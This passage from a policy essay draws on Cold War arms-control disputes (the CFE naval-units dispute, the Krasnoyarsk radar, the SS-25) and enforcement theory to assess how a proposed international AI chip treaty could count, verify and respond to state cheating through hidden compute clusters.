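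The move also cut the number of inspections. Each state had to accept routine visits in proportion to the number of units and sites it declared, and many Soviet units no longer had any weapons to declare. The Soviet count fell from about 1,500 to about 900. At the initial rate of 20 per cent, this meant 180 inspections instead of 300. An AI treaty that tied its inspection quota to the number of declared clusters would similarly let a government reduce its inspections by splitting clusters into pieces too small to declare.

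When the parties exchanged data just before the signing, American officials at first thought the Soviet figures were 20,000 to 40,000 items too low. But the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had sent Washington a detailed list of the withdrawals in October, and by January US intelligence had cut its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000.

### Three divisions join the navy

The Soviet data also showed that the high command had reassigned three motor rifle divisions, which are infantry with armoured vehicles and tanks, from the army to the navy. Accounts differ on whether they went to the naval infantry (the Soviet marines) or to a new coastal defence force. The Soviet Union declared the weapons of both but did not count them towards its limits, and it left out two other organisations as well:

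| Holder | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | 2,631 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | 1,107 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,701 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Total | 933 | 3,444 | 1,080 | 5,457 |

Soviet diplomats argued that the treaty didn't apply to naval forces at all. The negotiating mandate, agreed in January 1989, gave them some support because it excluded naval forces. But the same mandate covered armed forces "based on land", and a tank in a coastal garrison is on land whoever commands it. The Soviet Union relied on the internal security exception for the vehicles of the rocket forces, which were responsible for nuclear missiles. It gave no explanation for the 18 civil defence vehicles.

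The other 21 signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected the naval argument. They held that a weapon inside the area counts unless a listed exception covers it. The American commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III* adds that a state claiming an exception has the burden of proof.

They could also point to naval aircraft. The parties dealt with these in a separate declaration, which allows each state up to 400 based permanently on land, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis*. This suggests that when negotiators wanted special treatment for naval equipment, they wrote it down. A Soviet lawyer might have replied that the declaration was needed because the treaty didn't cover the navy, but that is hard to reconcile with Article III, which covers "all" tanks in the area.

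### How the dispute ended

In December 1990 the chief American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow to object. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, refused to consider any change, and Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". Each state had until mid-February to correct its data. The Soviet Union gave way on some smaller holdings, such as those of DOSAAF, an organisation that gave civilians military training, but not on the naval units.

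The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the White House would not send the treaty to the Senate for ratification until the Soviet Union complied. In March the new Soviet foreign minister asked James Baker, the US secretary of state, to reconsider. According to the history on the Federation of American Scientists website, Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules."

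In May Gorbachev sent the chief of the general staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with a new offer. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security* later reported that Moiseyev had orders not to come home without a solution. The two foreign ministers reached agreement on 1 June, and the 22 signatories met in Vienna on 14 June to adopt it.

The terms are in the Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), which the other 21 accepted in statements of their own:

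- The naval units could keep their weapons, but could not exceed the numbers they had in November 1990.
- Those weapons would use up part of the Soviet limits. With 933 tanks in the naval units, all other Soviet forces in the area could have at most 12,217.
- The Soviet Union would reduce its holdings by a further 3,738 items, exactly as many as the naval units had.
- The rocket forces' 1,701 vehicles would not count, but those forces could not add to them or acquire heavier weapons.
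- Other states could request challenge inspections of the naval units, though not routine ones.
- In future, all land-based weapons in the treaty's categories would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the parties had specifically exempted them.

Half of the required destruction or conversion of weapons had to take place inside the treaty area. American lawyers pointed out that half of 933 tanks is 466.5. The Soviet negotiators thought it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

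Neither side had to admit that it had been wrong about Article III. The US government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* explains that the drafters invented the phrase "in the Treaty-limited categories" to avoid saying whether the treaty already limited the naval weapons. The Soviet Union also made its promises "outside the framework of the Treaty", though they were as binding as the treaty itself. Some senators objected that the Senate should have ratified the treaty on condition that Moscow accepted the correct reading. They expected that Moscow would have given in, but nobody tested this. The treaty came into force in November 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

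### What the rule did and what bargaining did

The wording of Article III made the other governments' case much easier because they only had to show that the weapons were in the area and that no exception applied. The Soviet Union's own data established the first point. The governments didn't have to prove why Moscow had reassigned the divisions or who had ordered it. The rule also gave the negotiators a precise figure for the remedy.

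But the argument from the treaty's text did not persuade the Soviet high command, which held its position on the naval units for six months. The other parties could withhold ratification, and the United States lost little by waiting. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee expected the treaty to require no destruction of American weapons, as long as planned transfers to allies went ahead. Meanwhile, Gorbachev was losing power at home, and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart.

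Moscow also gained from bargaining. The exemption for its rocket forces covered almost a third of the disputed weapons, and American experts accepted it partly because they worried about the safety of Soviet nuclear materials. Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany complained that the two big powers were settling everyone's treaty between themselves. Smaller parties to the MIRI draft might well make the same complaint.

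Since the same governments bargained over both Soviet moves at about the same time, a comparison gives some idea of how much the rule contributed:

| | Moved beyond the Urals | Reassigned to naval units |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 57,300 | 3,738 |
| Position under Article III | Outside the area | Inside the area, with no exception |
| Kind of Soviet promise | Political | Legally binding |
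| Further reductions promised | 14,500 | 3,738 |
| Reductions as a share of the items | 25% | 100% |

The Soviet government made its pledge about the weapons beyond the Urals in the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). The pledge uses "will" where the binding statement uses "shall", and the other parties had no right to inspect the results on the ground. The Jamestown Foundation reported in 1996 that Russia was still promising to honour the pledge.

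The other parties got a firmer promise and a much larger share where the treaty text supported their position. The comparison is imperfect because destroying all 57,300 weapons would have cost far more, and weapons beyond the Urals worried NATO less than weapons in Europe. It still suggests that the counting rule affected what bargaining could achieve, though the rule alone could not make the Soviet Union comply.

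### Tanks in caves and chips in rooms

The Soviet case is most relevant to a government that moves its chips openly. Suppose a ministry has declared 5,000 H100s, transfers them to the army, and argues that the treaty does not cover military computing. Everyone would know where the chips were, and the dispute would be about law, as it mostly was in 1991. A clause that counted all AI chips "irrespective of assignment" would settle most of this dispute in advance. The clause would be useful even though the MIRI draft's definition of a cluster contains no military exception, because the Soviet Union claimed a naval exception that Article III did not contain.

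Counting the army's chips toward a limit would not guarantee that inspectors could check them. The Soviet naval units escaped routine inspection even after their weapons counted toward the treaty's limits, and the MIRI draft also gives inspectors less access to sites sensitive for national security. A government might therefore transfer chips to its army just to make them harder to check.

The case helps much less with the hidden room of 15 chips. The Soviet Union listed the reassigned weapons in its data because it was claiming a right to keep them, and it couldn't do that without admitting they existed. A government with a covert project would deny having the chips, so an inspector would have to find them before anyone could argue about which rule applied.

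Tanks are also much easier to see than chips. The treaty generally defines a tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes, while 15 H100s fit in two servers. Yet even with satellites, the United States had trouble working out when Soviet weapons left covered storage in the autumn of 1990. About 3,000 items reached their destinations after the signing and may still have been in the treaty area on the day it was signed. Some observers suspected that the Soviet Union had left out as many as 18,000, and the Senate committee concluded that nobody would ever be able to confirm this. The dispute was therefore partly about facts, and the equivalent facts about chips would be harder to establish.

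The committee did consider a case similar to the 15-chip room: tanks hidden in caves around a country. Satellites would struggle to find them, though a defector might reveal them. But the committee thought that many small groups of tanks mattered much less than the same number organised into divisions. An army has to gather scattered tanks and train their crews before it can use them, which gives the other side some warning, whereas chips can work together without leaving their rooms, as in Rahman's simulation. So NATO could tolerate a few undiscovered tanks more easily than the parties to a chip treaty could tolerate a few undiscovered rooms.

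A government could hide chips at small sites, where they wouldn't count, just as equipment beyond the Urals didn't count under the CFE treaty. Counting chips by national total would close that gap in the rules, but a government could still scatter its chips and lose the records during negotiations. The MIRI draft's ban on breaking up clusters would come too late to prevent this, because it applies only once the treaty takes effect. The drafters could instead base each state's obligations on what it held on an earlier date, such as the day negotiations opened. The CFE negotiators had Soviet figures from July 1988, more than two years before the signing, but the treaty used the figures from the signing.

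The timing of the dispute also helped the other parties, who could withhold ratification because the treaty was not yet in force. A delay of a few months did them little harm. The same tactic would be riskier for governments that fear advanced AI, since companies could keep training larger models during the delay. If the evasion were discovered after a chip treaty had taken effect, the other parties would have no ratification left to withhold, and they could not withdraw in protest without also releasing the evader from its limits.

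## What can follow a finding without a prosecutor

Governments that catch another member of a chip treaty cheating have to work out their own response, because nobody will prosecute. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, thought that negotiators neglected this problem. He published "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, during negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when much of the debate was about how to detect secret tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* (Roberts, 2001) quotes Iklé's warning that even very reliable inspections would not deter a state that expected to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

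A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, had sorted the possible reactions into four kinds: world opinion turning against the violator, a political response by the injured country, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because he thought its memory was short. Restoration had a different weakness, and he summed up the cheater's view of it as "heads you lose, tails we're even". A state that secretly breaks a test ban gets ahead if nobody notices. If somebody does notice, its rival only starts testing too, as it would have done without a treaty.

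He concluded that the injured states had to be visibly ready to go beyond restoration, even though this would mean higher defence spending and a riskier arms race. Under an AI treaty, restoration would be counterproductive as well as weak. If China discovered a covert American project and responded by resuming its own large training runs, both countries would be doing what the treaty was meant to prevent.

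### Enforcement by exclusion

A community can enforce its laws without police or prisons by denying the benefits of cooperation and membership to people who disobey its rules. Hathaway and Shapiro's *Outcasting* (2011) describes this method, with examples including medieval Iceland and the law of the Catholic Church. Their summary for the law blog Opinio Juris, also titled *Outcasting* (2011), gives the example of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO can't send anyone to remove an illegal tariff, but if a country loses a case and keeps the tariff, the WTO can allow the winner to withdraw trade benefits of equivalent value.

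The requirement of equivalent value makes this a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so it may not deter much. A powerful member can also disable such a system, as the United States did at the WTO by blocking the appointment of new judges to the Appellate Body, which could no longer hear appeals after December 2019. A government that lost a case could then avoid a binding ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard.

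The MIRI draft also relies on outcasting, which works best against a state that needs something the others can withhold. Article I allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised, and under Article XI a member that breaks the rules may have to give up hardware. This would be a severe penalty for a country that imports all its chips. It would be milder for China, which makes some of its own, and for the United States, whose companies design most of the world's chips.

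Sceptics reply that governments withhold cooperation when it suits them, whatever the law requires, and Roberts gives plenty of evidence for this. Middle Eastern members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. Some permanent members of the UN Security Council came to care more about Iraqi oil than about Iraqi weapons. Governments also sometimes found it easier to question American evidence than to act on it. Declassified documents show that American leaders also obscured some nuclear violations when they thought a country's progress was irreversible and might encourage others to follow.

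One answer to the sceptics is that responding is often in other states' interest. The legal scholar Blandford argues that a state that breaks a security commitment reveals a threatening lack of restraint. Historically, its rivals have responded by forming alliances against it, arming themselves and refusing informal cooperation. This explains why neighbours react, but not why a distant country would give up trade. If every government shared MIRI's belief that superintelligence built anywhere would kill everyone, even distant countries would have a strong reason to respond. A government that doubted this belief would have less reason to make sacrifices over forty rooms on another continent.

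Another critic asks, in *The Sovereigntist Premise of Hathaway and Shapiro's Outcasting* (Opinio Juris, 2011), whether the theory depends too much on the idea that sovereignty is the foundation of international law. The objection has some force for AI, because a company with chips in three countries might hardly notice if other governments cut off one of those countries.

### How a shared rule changes the sum

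An aggregation rule can make it harder for governments to disagree about whether a violation has occurred, though it can't make them willing to act on one. Under a limit per site, a minister who wants to keep trading with the cheater can point out that every site is lawful. Under a limit on the national total, the same minister would have to either dispute the count or admit the violation and explain why his government was ignoring it.

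Suppose a response works only if five governments join it, because any one of them could otherwise supply the cheater. Under a vague rule, each has an 80 per cent chance of concluding that the facts amount to a violation. If they decide independently, all five reach that conclusion about 33 per cent of the time (0.8^5). Under a clear rule, each has a 95 per cent chance, and all five agree about 77 per cent of the time. If they act in nine out of ten cases where they all agree, about 30 per cent of findings lead to a response under the vague rule and about 70 per cent under the clear one.

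That difference can decide whether cheating pays. The earlier calculation for a domestic offence still works if r, the chance that others respond to a finding, replaces the chance of punishment. The expected loss is then d × r × L, where d is still the chance of detection and L the cheater's loss. Suppose the gain from cheating is 100 and L is 300:

| Chance of detection | Expected loss if others act on 30% of findings | Expected loss if others act on 70% of findings |
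|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 105 |
| 80% | 72 | 168 |
| 100% | 90 | 210 |

With a 50 per cent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile if others act on 30 per cent of findings but not if they act on 70 per cent. The break-even point is about 67 per cent. If others act on only 30 per cent, even certain detection doesn't deter, because the expected loss is 90 and the gain is 100. These figures illustrate Iklé's argument. His point about restoration follows from the same calculation, because if the response only takes away the gain, L is 100 and the expected loss can't reach 100 unless both detection and response are certain.

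Inspections can also reduce the value of evasion, an effect the table leaves out. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) offers a framework in which verification affects both this value and the chance of detection. An evader who has to work slowly in small rooms to avoid inspectors gets less from the project. If the gain falls from 100 to 80, others need to respond to only 53 per cent of findings, rather than 67.

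### A lead that nobody can undo

The calculation assumes that the other states can still impose the penalty when they discover the cheating. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the project finishes before then and gives its owner too large an advantage for anyone to punish the cheating. With responses to 70 per cent of findings, the expected loss falls from 105 to 84, which is less than the gain of 100, so cheating is worthwhile again. The gain might also be far more than 100. For a government that expects a permanent military advantage, almost no later penalty would be large enough to deter cheating.

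The prospect of a decisive and lasting lead could prevent a treaty. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an article in the security magazine War on the Rocks, that a state expecting such a lead would have no incentive to let others monitor it.

Supporters of the MIRI draft can reply that a government would see no gain in cheating if it believed superintelligence would destroy it too. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) described superintelligence as self-destructive, because a misaligned system would kill its builders along with everyone else. But a treaty needs deterrence mainly for governments that don't believe this.

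The threat of a later response is better suited to a split project than to an open breakout, because a split project takes longer. In Rahman's simulation, an evader using small rooms needed about two years to finish a run, so if inspectors found the rooms halfway through, the other parties would have about a year to respond. A government that openly misused its declared clusters could finish much sooner. At the chip speed assumed in the draft's 16-chip limit, 10,000 H100s would reach the prohibited 10^24 operations in about 28 hours, less than the 36 hours Article XI allows for acknowledging a complaint.

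The calculation also leaves out how a response can harm the states that make it. Sanctions hurt exporters at home, and Iklé thought an injured state might hold back to protect other policies it considered more important. A cheater can give such states another reason to hold back by threatening to retaliate. The cheater also has to guess how others will react, and governments differ in how much risk they accept. Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better against cautious violators than against adventurous ones.

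### A radar in Siberia and a missile called the SS-25

Two Soviet disputes from the 1980s suggest how much the clarity of a rule matters. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build new early-warning radars only along the edge of their own territory, facing outward. A radar deep inside the country could help guide missile defences, which the treaty restricted.

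In 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory. The Soviet government said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed anywhere. So even this fairly clear rule depended partly on the radar's purpose. But anyone with satellite photographs could check its location and direction, and American officials argued that it looked like known Soviet early-warning radars.

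The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1988 the United States said it could not conclude a new strategic weapons treaty while the Krasnoyarsk radar remained. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. The following month its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

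The SS-25 dispute ended differently. The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), signed in 1979, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union one new type of light intercontinental missile each. The Soviet Union used its allowance for the SS-24 and described the SS-25 as a modernised version of the much older SS-13. A missile counted as new if it differed from the old one by more than 5 per cent in any of several respects, including throw-weight, which is roughly the load a missile can carry towards its target.

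American officials calculated that the SS-25's throw-weight was well over the limit. Soviet officials replied that the Americans had underestimated the throw-weight of the older SS-13. The treaty contained an exact percentage but no agreed throw-weight for the SS-13, so each side could calculate a different result. The Soviet Union never admitted a violation and kept the SS-25. In 1986 President Reagan, citing Soviet violations, announced that the United States would no longer observe the treaty's limits.

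A chip treaty could run into the same trouble. Suppose the limit were 16 H100-equivalents per room, and a government designed its own chip and kept the specifications secret. Inspectors might rate a room at 18 while the government rated it at 14. Before the parties could apply the limit, they would need an agreed list of ratings for existing chips and a way to test new ones.

The contrast between the two cases is only weak evidence for clear rules, because the cases differed in other ways. The 1972 treaty was in force, whereas SALT II never was. The radar was unfinished, while the SS-25 was a valuable weapon. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted better relations with Washington. Roberts found few examples of states returning to compliance without a change of regime, and cites Russia as one that needed it.

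Neither case brought quick results. *The Verification Issue*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, considered both the radar and the missile to be violations and complained that detection had not led to a swift response. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) treats Krasnoyarsk as one of four historical answers to Iklé's question, along with Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles and the cases of Iraq and North Korea. The responses it lists for an injured state include doing nothing, renegotiating, imposing sanctions, breaking another agreement in return and taking military action. It also asks whether the violator cared more about the outcome than the states trying to stop it, which matters for AI because a government may want a secret model more than other governments want to punish it.

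### A suspect on the council

The United States took its complaints against the Soviet Union to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body in which the two countries had an equal say. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, called it "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". The MIRI draft has a similar problem, because Article III.3 requires both the United States and China to agree to the Executive Council's "proactive" decisions.

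Suppose American intelligence agencies suspect that a Chinese ministry runs forty rooms with 15 chips each. The United States can raise its concern under Article XI and, if the answer doesn't satisfy it, ask for a challenge inspection under Article X. The council must approve the inspection by consensus, so China can block it. Even if China agrees, it can still delay the inspection, because it and the United States must both approve the inspectors. A 24-hour deadline for access begins only after the council has called for the inspection. During that time, officials from another member may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave.

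If the inspectors find evidence of a violation, China could probably block a finding of violation too, though Article XI.3 has no voting rule of its own. A lawyer could argue that a ruling on past conduct isn't proactive, but the draft would then have no rule for when the council's two members disagree.

Barring the suspect from voting would leave the accuser as the only judge on a council of two, though it would be an obvious fix on a larger one. The council would need more members, or an independent panel to make findings about its members.

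For inspections, the drafters could follow the Chemical Weapons Convention more closely. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the convention's, but their MIRI draft requires consensus to approve one. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. If the MIRI draft instead required consensus to stop an inspection, the United States and China could each insist on inspecting the other, up to the limit of 20 a year.

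Both governments might dislike this, because an inspection is also an opportunity to spy. The change also would not guarantee that anyone used it. In the first 25 years of the chemical weapons treaty, no member requested a challenge inspection.

The UN Security Council has a similar problem, because each of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on enforcement. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning its own invasion of Ukraine. The United States and China are also permanent members, so a complaint about either would face the same obstacle in the Security Council as in the Executive Council.

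A veto can also protect a permanent member's neighbour or ally. Roberts considered North Korea's violations beyond dispute, but China had made clear in the 1990s that it wouldn't accept sanctions. The permanent members lacked agreement on the response rather than on the facts. Sanctions still seem to have mattered. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said they helped persuade North Korea to freeze its programme in 1994. But later sanctions didn't stop the programme after North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

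### Acting without the council

Article XII of the draft lets a single state respond without waiting for the council:

| Step | Who decides | Could the United States or China block it if it were the suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge inspection (X.3) | The Executive Council, by consensus | Yes |
| Finding of a violation (XI.3) | The Executive Council | Probably |
| Trade restrictions, asset restrictions or visa bans (XII.2) | Any member | No |
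| Sabotage, seizure or military action (XII.3) | Any member with credible evidence | No |
| Later review of the action (XII.9) | The Executive Council | Probably, and so could the state that acted, if it is on the council |

The draft calls the stronger measures "protective actions". A state may use them only as a last resort, except in an emergency, and must keep them proportionate. It must state publicly what it is targeting and what would make it stop. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions.

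Article XII therefore avoids the veto on responding by letting the accuser decide whether the evidence is good enough, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. If the United States bombed a data centre, it would sit on the council that decided whether the attack was justified, and could probably block a finding against itself. If the council couldn't agree, the attacked country would have to decide whether its promise not to retaliate applied.

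The draft also bases these actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would doubt that a training run in forty rented rooms is an armed attack.

Military action against a nuclear-armed state would also be extremely dangerous, so the threat may not be believable. A frightening penalty can therefore deter less than a moderate one that governments are more willing to use. Suppose the cheater would lose 3,000 in an air strike, ten times the loss in the earlier example, but other governments would carry one out after only 2 per cent of findings. With a 50 per cent chance of detection in both cases, the expected loss is 30, compared with 45 from a penalty of 300 that follows 30 per cent of findings.

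Scher and colleagues reasonably argue that describing these measures openly makes deterrence clearer and allows the treaty to limit their misuse. They also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. But trade restrictions, which Article XII lets any member use as a first step, are a much more believable response than bombs to a violation as small as a few undeclared rooms.

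### Consequences agreed in advance

Governments could avoid some of these arguments by choosing the response before anyone is under suspicion. Daley proposes this for a limited agreement in which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. The two countries would agree on what counts as a significant breach and on graduated consequences, starting perhaps with closer inspection or a suspension of each other's market access. Daley also wants monitoring during training, because discovering a forbidden model after somebody has trained and copied it provides "information, not a warning".

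Agreement in advance would be hard to reach. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers reflected political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and the negotiators never agreed on a full ban. Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to decide how to add up the parts of a distributed run, and opponents of any treaty could cite every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the treaty was unverifiable.

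The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran showed how a rule agreed in advance can stop a veto from blocking sanctions. Under Security Council Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could report that Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments. The earlier UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member could veto continued relief but not the return of sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September over the objections of Russia and China. Those two countries then refused to recognise the sanctions, and the procedure couldn't make them stop trading with Iran.

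A chip treaty could use the same device. If the technical body reported that a state had exceeded its national total, new chip deliveries to that state could stop after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council voted to continue them. A suspect on the council couldn't keep the deliveries going with its own vote alone. The drafters would have to change Article III.3, which lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, because a suspect might use that veto to block the report.

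This arrangement depends on a rule that inspectors can apply by counting. A treaty could hardly trigger sanctions automatically when a state "intended to evade" its limits, because somebody would first have to judge its intentions. Counts can be wrong, so the first automatic step should be mild and easy to reverse, such as extra inspections. Later steps could be harsher if the state refused to cooperate. Reliable penalties wouldn't need to be enormous. In the earlier example, a loss of 220 after 95 per cent of findings would give an expected loss of 104.5, just enough to outweigh the gain of 100.

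Hardware could make some consequences even more reliable. For states that might withdraw from the treaty, Scher and colleagues mention chips that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. The parties could use the same system against a state that broke the rules. New chips would stop working when their approval expired, even in rooms that inspectors hadn't found. The system wouldn't affect older chips that don't need approval, which a careful evader would choose for its hidden rooms. Each government would also have to accept that the other could switch off its hospitals' and companies' chips in a dispute unrelated to the treaty.
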